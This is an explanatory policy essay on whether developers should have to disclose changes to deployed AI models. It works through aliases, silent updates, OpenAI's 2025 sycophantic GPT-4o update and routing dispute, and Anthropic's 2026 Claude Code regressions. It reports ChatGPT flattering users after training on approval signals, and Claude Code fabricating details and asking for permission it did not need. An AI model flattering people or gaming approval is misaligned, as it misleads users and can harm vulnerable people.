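# Should developers be required to disclose changes to already deployed AI models?

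## How deployed AI models change and what a duty to disclose would require

A deployed AI model is one that people or businesses can already use. The term here also covers the software through which the developer serves the model. After release, developers retrain these models, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, adjust safety filters, and swap one version for another under the same name. They announce only some of these changes. The policy question is whether the law should require developers to disclose them, and if so, which ones, to whom, how early and in how much detail.

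In May 2025, an update to one of Google's Gemini models disrupted a product for survivors of sexual violence. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, had built the product on Gemini to let survivors record their experiences and to turn their accounts into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps. After Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, Darcy found that it blocked this material even where he had set Google's filter controls to allow it. Some users got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients. In a post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the app's makers wrote that they had been arranging a five-figure monthly contract with Google at the time.

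Google had announced the new version. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, its product manager Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the old model name, which ended in the date 03-25, now pointed to the new model, "so no action is required". He described better coding and fewer errors in calling outside functions, but did not mention refusals. One forum user replied to the app's makers that a preview model was for testing, not for real products. That is a fair point, though Google now says customers may use its preview models in production.

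### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies publish about changes, sorts the possible changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the interface people use.

A developer can change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek began serving a new version of V4-Flash through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the new version kept the architecture and size of the old one, and the company redid only the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. After this retraining, V4-Flash scored well above the preview of V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. Weights can also change without further training, through quantization, which stores the numbers at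 lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

The system layer has more components that can change. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes, mainly to ChatGPT.

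| Part of the system | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions in every conversation, usually unseen by the user | On 22 January 2026 OpenAI updated the personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational |
| Safety classifier | Flags requests or answers, and can block or reroute them | Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own API lacks, as Abraham and Bucknall note |
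| Retrieval | Fetches documents or web pages for the model to answer from | In November 2026 DeepSeek added optional web search to its existing API |
| Tools | Let the model do things besides writing a reply | On 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, an editing workspace, from two GPT-5.5 models |
| Routing | Sends a request to one of several models without the user choosing | In October 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, where it had used reasoning models before |
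| Reasoning effort | Sets how much computation the model spends before it answers | On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking |

The Azure filter is a difference between two hosts rather than a change over time. But a host that added such a filter to an already deployed model would change what its customers get without changing the model's weights.

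At the surface, the same product name can cover different things in a chatbot and in an API. DeepSeek's 31 July upgrade applied only to its API, not to its app or website. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall also count substituting a model mid-session as a surface change. ChatGPT does something similar. Since March 2026, it has switched paying users who hit their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, as OpenAI announced at the time.

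### Snapshots and aliases

Businesses that build on someone else's model write its name into their own software. Some of these names are snapshots, which identify one fixed version each. A snapshot lets a customer "lock in a specific version of the model", according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI reference page for developers. Other names are aliases, which the model's developer can point to a newer version at any time.

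Aliases and snapshots can be hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Even a dated name can start to point to a different model, as happened with the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison objected to this in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a blog note written on the new model's release.

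A company that uses the alias `deepseek-chat` in its code gets each new model released under that name without changing the code. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months, from V2-0517, the first in DeepSeek's log, in May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Some were small repairs, such as a September 2025 release that reduced the mixing of Chinese and English in answers and was followed by another release a week later. Others introduced a new generation of the model, as when V3 replaced V2.5 in December 2024, sixteen days after the previous upgrade. The March 2025 release raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4 by DeepSeek's figures, and also changed the model's style of writing in Chinese.

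In April 2026 DeepSeek redirected the name again, this time to V4-Flash, and scheduled the name's retirement for 24 July. It has since changed the models behind other names. `deepseek-flash` pointed to one model in September 2026 and to an upgraded one from 17 October. `deepseek-v4-flash` has pointed to V4.1 since September, even though its name specifies V4, as a temporary measure for customers who had not switched.

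A true snapshot reduces uncertainty about whether a model's behaviour will change, but does not remove it. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name will stay constant for as long as the name exists. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers, or the sampling logic that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The company acknowledges that updates to these components occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and it tells customers that such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model acts strangely. Google promises less, saying that its stable models "usually don't change".

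### Silent updates and three kinds of change

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects the behaviour users see but is not publicly disclosed with a named version and an effective date. An undisclosed change to a classifier or a routing rule counts, even if the weights stay the same. The ten releases behind `deepseek-chat` were not silent updates, because DeepSeek logged each with a version and a date, even if few customers read the log.

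The definition requires developers to write very little. In its entry for 5 November 2024, OpenAI stated only that it had updated GPT-4o mini for certain groups of ChatGPT users, and did not describe what had changed. The Gemini case is similar. Google announced the switch, with both version names, on the day it happened, though forum users called it a silent redirect. Google did not announce the effect that mattered to Darcy.

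How much a developer could have announced depends on what it knew, and here it helps to keep three kinds of change apart.

Developers choose to make some changes that they understand reasonably well, such as the removal of canvas, and they can describe these in advance.

Some deliberate changes have unforeseen effects. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, to improve the length of the model's responses. It rolled the snapshot back less than a week later because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A notice on the day of deployment could have described the change and its purpose, but not the rise in flags.

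Some changes are bugs the developer does not know about. When OpenAI shortened thinking times on 10 January 2026, it also accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which users pick when they want the most careful answers. It restored the setting on 4 February. The release notes describe all of this in an entry for 4 February and have no separate entry for 10 January. OpenAI could have announced the intended cuts when it made them, but the accidental one only after somebody noticed it.

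A policy, a side effect and a fault can look identical from outside. Google told reporters that it knew of Darcy's complaint. It had not explained the cause of the refusals when Techzine wrote about them, so the people affected could not tell which of the three was responsible.

### The parts of a disclosure duty

To be workable, a rule requiring developers to disclose changes must specify what triggers disclosure, who receives it, when it is due, what it must contain, how it can be checked, and what exceptions apply.

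The trigger determines which changes must be disclosed. According to Abraham and Bucknall, existing frameworks use terms such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly saying which changes qualify. Proposed triggers range from measured shifts in behaviour to changes to any component on a list. In *Update Opacity*, a philosophical paper on how people lose track of changing AI systems, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that disclosing every update would overwhelm users with information of little value and disrupt their work. They also consider total silence unacceptable and a freeze on updates unworkable, since a model that never changes becomes outdated as the world changes.

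A developer may disclose a change to users, business customers, regulators or the public, and these groups can learn of it at different times. DeepSeek's public log gives 21 August 2025 as the date of the switch to V3.1, while its email to API customers, *Important Update* (2025), is dated 22 August.

The timing of a required disclosure can interfere with safety, for example when a developer discovers that its model is giving dangerous medical advice and has a correction ready.

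Under prior approval, the developer cannot release a correction until someone else agrees to it. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, which are those whose purpose raises concerns about safety or rights. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a provider must have such a system reassessed if a change was not anticipated in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

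Prior notice requires a developer to wait before making a change, but not to get anyone's consent. Google promises an email two weeks before it moves its "latest" aliases to a new version, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT users ninety days' notice before it retired its o3 model. These periods are workable for a planned replacement, but if they applied to the medical correction, the bad advice would continue for two weeks or three months.

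Simultaneous notice goes out with the change, as Kilpatrick's post did. It delays the change only by the time needed to prepare the notice, which is trivial for a single sentence but less so if the rule requires new test results.

Later notice cannot delay a fix, but it comes too late for people who relied on the model in the meantime, like the users who chose Extended thinking during those weeks in January. For a bug the developer has not found, later notice is the only kind possible.

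Two of the four timings, prior approval and prior notice, can by design delay an urgent fix. Lawmakers who want either for ordinary changes need an exception for emergencies, perhaps one that postpones the notice rather than waiving it.

Describing a model change in a useful way is difficult. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how responses from an updated GPT-4o differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. DeepSeek usually gives benchmark scores, which are of little help to customers whose tasks don't resemble any benchmark. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the nonprofit research group TAIRC, offers a more practical list. It calls for enough information for affected users to identify what changed and the intended scope of the change, judge whether earlier tests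 still hold, find a stable replacement if there is one, and know when they must retest or migrate. It does not call for the disclosure of weights or training data.

Outsiders can verify a developer's notice only if they can compare it with what is running. One technique is the content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with one, so a tester who recorded the hash can confirm months later that the same files are in use. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they surveyed.

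Exceptions specify what a developer may leave out or disclose later. TAIRC acknowledges that detailed disclosures can expose security weaknesses, trade secrets or ways to misuse a model, and that some infrastructure changes don't affect anyone's results.

### Who wants what from a notice

Users learn from experience when to trust a system and which warnings to take seriously, but after an update that knowledge may be out of date without their realizing it. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when the same input now yields a different output and the user cannot say why. A long technical document does not help much, because a clinician in the middle of acute care has no time to open it. A short warning at the right moment would be more useful, limited to the few changes that should alter how much the clinician relies on the answer.

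Downstream developers, the businesses that build on another company's model, want more exact information. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, for the date when `gpt-4o` began pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. A reply offered a list of which alias pointed to which snapshot instead of the date. Another business, in *Clarification needed*, had a pinned snapshot of GPT-5 mini in production and could not tell whether a retirement notice covered only that snapshot or the whole family. The recommended replacement cost more, and the company ran a high volume of cheap classification tasks, so the answer affected its budget as well as its code. Darcy, by contrast, wanted the old behaviour back. No notice could have given him that, but a few weeks' warning and continued access to the March version would have given him time to look for another supplier.

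Researchers need to know which system produced a result. TAIRC's essay cites a comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some measured results improved and others declined. Code from the June versions seemed to run less often, but it did better once the researchers corrected its superficial formatting. A changed score is therefore evidence that something changed, but only weak evidence of what changed. A dated record of versions lets researchers distinguish a change in the model from a flaw in their own test. They also want the old version to remain available so they can rerun the test.

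Regulators have a related problem with higher stakes. Safety reports and monitoring rules are based on the assumption that the public is using the same model that was evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that outsiders cannot currently confirm this. Regulators also cannot infer from a chatbot's behavior how the API version behaves in other companies' products. To be useful to a regulator, a notice needs to link the change to a particular safety evaluation and state whether the developer has repeated that evaluation.

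Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist fixed thresholds, which would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and take away some of the flexibility that unannounced updates allow. Self-interest explains part of that resistance. But a company also needs to know, when it makes a change, whether the duty applies. If the trigger is vague, the company must either report every trivial adjustment or risk a penalty for one it thought harmless.

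## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, short explanation. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published a longer account of how it had trained and tested the model, so outsiders know a fair amount about what the company knew before the launch.

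### Rollout and rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On 25 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. In a release note the same day, OpenAI described better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which it hoped would make the model more proactive.

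Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than forty current and former employees. By 26 April, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

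OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Altman said on Tuesday that free users already had the earlier version and that paying users would get it later that day.

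The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic to some degree. Staff called it GG and the April update HH. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. It publicly described GG as having "more balanced responses", and in its release note of 29 April it said only that it had reverted the latest update because of sycophancy. A reader of that note could reasonably have thought the problem was over. The Times later found nearly fifty cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it did not attribute them to a particular version.

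### How the update made the model sycophantic

OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, its engineers tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into one model.

To train the model, engineers first fine-tune a base model on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts shapes the finished model's behaviour.

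The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It was less sure about the effect of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but perhaps not in general.

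The fault came from a combination of changes, which matters for the design of a disclosure rule. If OpenAI had published an accurate list of every component it had changed, readers would not have learned from it that the model now flattered people.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the results of the A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and habits. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. But a flattering model should do well on such a test. The new reward signal had trained the model to get much the same kind of approval that the A/B test measured, so the test was a poor check on that signal.

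The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it ran before deployment tracked it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model felt slightly off. The company chose to trust the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

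The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, some of OpenAI's staff had found the fault, but the people who decided on the launch trusted the metrics more.

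### What a duty to disclose would have achieved

OpenAI also admitted to communication errors. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and its release notes had contained too little information. The dated note and Altman's post did make the update public. But OpenAI gave the new GPT-4o no version name to distinguish it from the old one, so it was arguably a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

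Requiring OpenAI to describe the change would not have prevented the harm. OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to report, and the people in charge thought they were shipping an improvement, so a fuller notice would probably have just listed more improvements. OpenAI's release notes for the March update had several paragraphs on coding, following instructions and what it called "fuzzy" improvements in understanding what users meant, but they did not mention excessive agreeableness either.

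A duty to disclose known limitations, including serious objections from the company's own testers, might have done more. OpenAI would have had to either publish the testers' doubts about HH or decide that they were unfounded, and either step might have prompted it to reconsider the update. But such a duty could also give companies a reason to stop recording their testers' doubts.

A dated notice is more useful for tracing a problem after release. A better notice would have done little for ChatGPT's users, since they blamed the update within a day or so and OpenAI acted on the Sunday. They also could not have found the underlying cause, which lay in reward signals that only OpenAI could examine.

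Downstream developers had more to gain from disclosure. The API alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, as The Decoder noted, so the tone of a product that used it could change over a weekend. In March OpenAI had told developers that the alias now pointed to the new version, but its April note did not mention the API. If a company's customer service bot suddenly began to flatter customers, its engineers would have had to check their own prompts and code before concluding that the model was responsible. One line giving the alias and the date of the change would have shortened that search. A business that needed stability could also have avoided the alias, and The Decoder pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models as the more stable choice.

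Someone testing ChatGPT between Friday and Tuesday could have encountered HH, then HH with a new system prompt, then GG. OpenAI logged the switches to HH and GG but not the system prompt it added on Sunday night as a fix, which it described in its post of 2 May. Requiring notice before the fix would have kept the sycophantic model in place for longer, but a one-line log entry published with the fix would have taken minutes.

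Early access might have helped more than any notice. The people in the A/B test liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users disliked it as soon as they got it. In its account of the failure, the company said it planned to let volunteers test and comment on some updates before launch. Volunteers who know they are testing something can describe a problem that no existing metric covers, though they might also have liked the flattery.

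### OpenAI's promise and its record since

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, as it does for major launches. Later in the post, it commits only to "try to communicate even subtle changes" that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but he compared the 2 May post to a good engineering report on an outage and expected ChatGPT to finally get release notes (Willison, 2025).

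OpenAI has since logged many small changes, some of them late. The examples in the table come from its Model Release Notes and its *ChatGPT release notes*, which also cover features and subscriptions.

| Change | When OpenAI logged it | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's system instructions | 12 May 2025 | An adjustment to make sure ChatGPT uses its image generator when someone wants an image |
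| o4-mini snapshot | 6 June 2025, when withdrawing it | The snapshot had been live for less than a week; OpenAI had not logged its release |
| GPT-5's default personality | 15 August 2025 | A warmer tone, with no increase in sycophancy on internal tests |
| GPT-5.2's thinking times | 4 February 2026, 25 days after the first cut | Two deliberate reductions and one accidental one |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's style | 10 February 2026 | More measured answers, with the most important information first |
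| GPT-5.3 Instant's phrasing | 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

The August entry is the clearest improvement on April. OpenAI was again making a model friendlier, but this time it told users it had tested for the specific fault such a change might cause, though they had no way to check the result. It also began to announce updates it considered minor. Altman described the February update as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

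The o4-mini and thinking-time entries are less reassuring, because in both cases OpenAI logged the original change only when it had a fault to correct. If the changes had caused no trouble, OpenAI might never have logged them, and outsiders cannot count any unlogged changes.

OpenAI kept the promise about limitations for a while. In June 2025 it warned that a voice update could reduce audio quality and that the voice feature still sometimes produced sounds resembling advertisements. The same month, it warned that a search update might lead to longer answers. By 2026 such warnings had become rare for incremental updates. Between January and May of that year, OpenAI logged five updates to its Instant models, describing the improvements but mentioning no drawbacks apart from the removal of canvas in May.

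### The routing dispute of September 2025

The most serious dispute about the promise concerned a change that did not alter GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing older models they had used as therapists, friends or romantic partners, Fortune (2025) reported. On 12 August, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users. Those who used it after that had chosen it over the new default.

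On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its example was a conversation in which the system detected signs of acute distress. It gave no start date.

In late September, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he said that the system switched models message by message in response to "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics covered more than acute distress, and that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models.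 It also reported one user's technical analysis, which found that the system often rerouted harmless personal messages.

Paying customers, who could not turn the routing off, were angry. One complained of "silent overrides", as Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. Another asked for help on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. OpenAI's support staff had told this user about the routing test, but the user still suspected a bug that the company had not noticed. A dated public notice would have let the user check the staff's explanation.

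OpenAI did not mention the safety routing in its release notes until 3 October, when it announced that distressed conversations would now go to an updated GPT-5 Instant. It had good reasons for wanting better answers in such conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 27 October, reported that work on the default model had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI had given notice on 2 September and still started the test that month, so adding a start date and an accurate description of the scope would hardly have slowed it down.

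OpenAI had promised to announce updates to models. Read literally, that promise was not broken, because GPT-4o had not been updated, but this distinction matters little to someone who selected GPT-4o and received an answer from GPT-5. A legal duty to disclose only changes in a model's weights would not cover such a switch either.

Turley described the routing as a test, and it is difficult to decide whether a disclosure rule should cover tests. Exempting them would let a developer change what paying customers receive and call it a test, but covering every test would have required OpenAI to give separate notice for each of the handful of GPT-4o candidates it tried on users before choosing HH. One workable compromise would be to require notice of any test that overrides a user's choice.

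## Anthropic's Claude Code changes of spring 2026

Claude Code is a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The user describes a task, and the model reads and edits the project's files and runs commands to carry it out. Software called a harness supplies the model's system prompt and tools and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to this harness, and each made Claude Code worse for some users.

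The model's weights and the API stayed the same, so companies that called Claude directly were unaffected. The changes did reach Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) and the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents). Anthropic explained what had happened in a postmortem dated 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

### The three changes

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's reasoning effort to high by default. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had given slightly worse but much faster results on most tasks in its internal tests. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, explains that besides thinking time, the setting affects how many files Claude reads,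 how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic returned the setting to high on 7 April and now calls the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

The caching bug began on 26 March. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so Claude can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and empties the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who then returns to a long session has to wait, and pay, for Claude to process everything again. To reduce this burden, Anthropic's engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over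 an hour, but the bug made Claude Code delete it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

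On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

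### Why the cause was hard to find

The changes overlapped and affected different people. On 1 April, a user could have had both medium effort and the caching bug, or only medium effort if they never left a session idle. By Anthropic's dates, it had dealt with both problems by 11 April and introduced the length limit on 16 April. Together, users' reports looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating them in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

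Anthropic's own staff did not see the problem either. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested the public build missed it too. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave the code to its own models as an experiment, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

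Chance also makes small losses of quality hard to see. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Shandong University ran several models and harnesses on software tasks. When they reran an unchanged setup on the 45 hardest tasks, the result changed on a median of 13% of them, or about six tasks. Some of those would be new successes and others new failures, so the total score would change by less. But a programmer who sees Claude fail at something it managed last week can't conclude much from that. A 3% drop on one evaluation would be very hard to notice in ordinary work.

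Willison (2026) concluded after the postmortem that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though in the harness and not the models. Habit may still explain some of the complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) had raised the possibility that users had got used to a tool that once seemed magical and had begun to notice its flaws.

### The evidence users gathered

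People posted side-by-side answers, benchmark scores and prompts on X, GitHub and Reddit. The most thorough analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately. It also made more mistakes, stopped too early and asked for permission it didn't need.

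Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered Laurenzo on GitHub and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News. She had estimated that Claude's depth of thinking had already fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the interface to reduce delay, and that the transcripts stored on users' machines no longer contained it, so she had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He said the change affected only the interface, not how Claude thinks.

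Even if he was right, the change took evidence away from people trying to work out what had happened. One Hacker News user replied that he read the reasoning so he could stop Claude when it went in the wrong direction. A disclosure rule that covered only changes in behaviour would not apply to this change, although the change made later shifts in behaviour harder to study.

InfoQ judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified. The symptoms do match, since lower effort means reading fewer files, but the dates fit less well because the shift she measured began in February, before the first of the three changes, which came on 4 March. Hidden reasoning could explain her figure for thinking depth, but not why Claude read fewer files.

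Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to reason, may be another cause. After reading five transcripts from a user, Cherny reported that every request had used high effort, so the lowered default was not the cause there. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number for a payment service, and he suspected adaptive thinking. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. The company may have ruled it out by then, but outsiders cannot tell, so the list of three causes could be incomplete.

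### What Anthropic had told its users

In a Fortune article of 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" reduced the default effort and that many users thought the company had not drawn attention to the change. Anthropic disagreed, and a spokesperson pointed to the changelog, the public list of updates to Claude Code. Cherny said the company had introduced the change with a dialog box that let people opt out, and had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic referred it to Cherny's X post of 6 March.

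| Notice of the lower effort | Who could see it | Who was likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog entry, 4 March | Anyone who read the release notes | People who did not read them, and users on plans the entry left out |
| Dialog box with an opt-out | People who opened Claude Code themselves | People who clicked past it, and teams running Claude Code from automated scripts |
| Effort level on the first few openings | The same people | Anyone who did not remember the earlier level |
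| Cherny's post on X, 6 March | People who followed him or saw it shared | Most other users |

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in its changelog, so it was not a silent update for the people named there. But not every user saw the notice. One told Cherny on Hacker News that he had learned of the new default only when the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that fixing the problem took him perhaps a day. Nolan reported that Pro customers who used Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not change the setting at the time, so notice would have been of little use to them.

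The March changelog entry was also narrower than the change. It announced medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, according to the copy on the tracking site NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. The April entry, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, raised the default from medium to high for Team and Enterprise customers, people paying by API key, and people using Claude through other companies' clouds. So Enterprise customers had been on medium too, though the March entry had not named them. The April entry did not mention Max subscribers, whose default Anthropic had lowered in March. According to the postmortem, which does not distinguish between plans, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The April entry may have been incomplete, or Max subscribers may have got high effort back later. Max subscribers could not have told from the two entries which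 setting applied to them.

In the same March release, Anthropic removed two older models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, from Claude Code on its own API. If a user had pinned either model, Anthropic automatically switched them to Opus 4.6. Customers who had pinned a model to avoid surprises therefore got a different one, and those on the Max and Team plans got it at the newly lowered effort. Anthropic announced this in one line at the end of the entry.

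Lines like these are easy to overlook. The April entry lists the new default between support for an Amazon service and a clickable header for Slack messages. Anthropic publishes such entries often, sometimes more than one a day. For example, its Claude Code changelog has separate entries for two versions released on 16 April (Anthropic, 2026).

In its postmortem, Anthropic did not describe giving any notice of the caching change or the length limit. InfoQ quoted a Hacker News commenter who thought it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and who asked Anthropic to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed".

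With little information to go on, many people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was weakening Claude to save money or to free capacity for Mythos, a larger model it was testing. Anthropic denied this and said it never intentionally degrades its models. According to InfoQ, some users told Fortune they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early responses.

A dated notice would not have settled why Anthropic made the caching change, because outsiders can check the date of a change against their own records but not the reason for it. Even in the postmortem, Anthropic described the purpose in two ways, first as reducing delay and then as reducing what it cost users to resume a session. The two are compatible, since reprocessing a long conversation is both slow and expensive, but one sceptic on Hacker News took "latency" to be an excuse for cutting Anthropic's own costs.

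### What Anthropic did afterwards

On 23 April, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said it would keep testing the effect of individual lines and have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets. Any change that might make Claude less capable would go through a monitored waiting period, a wider set of evaluations and a gradual release.

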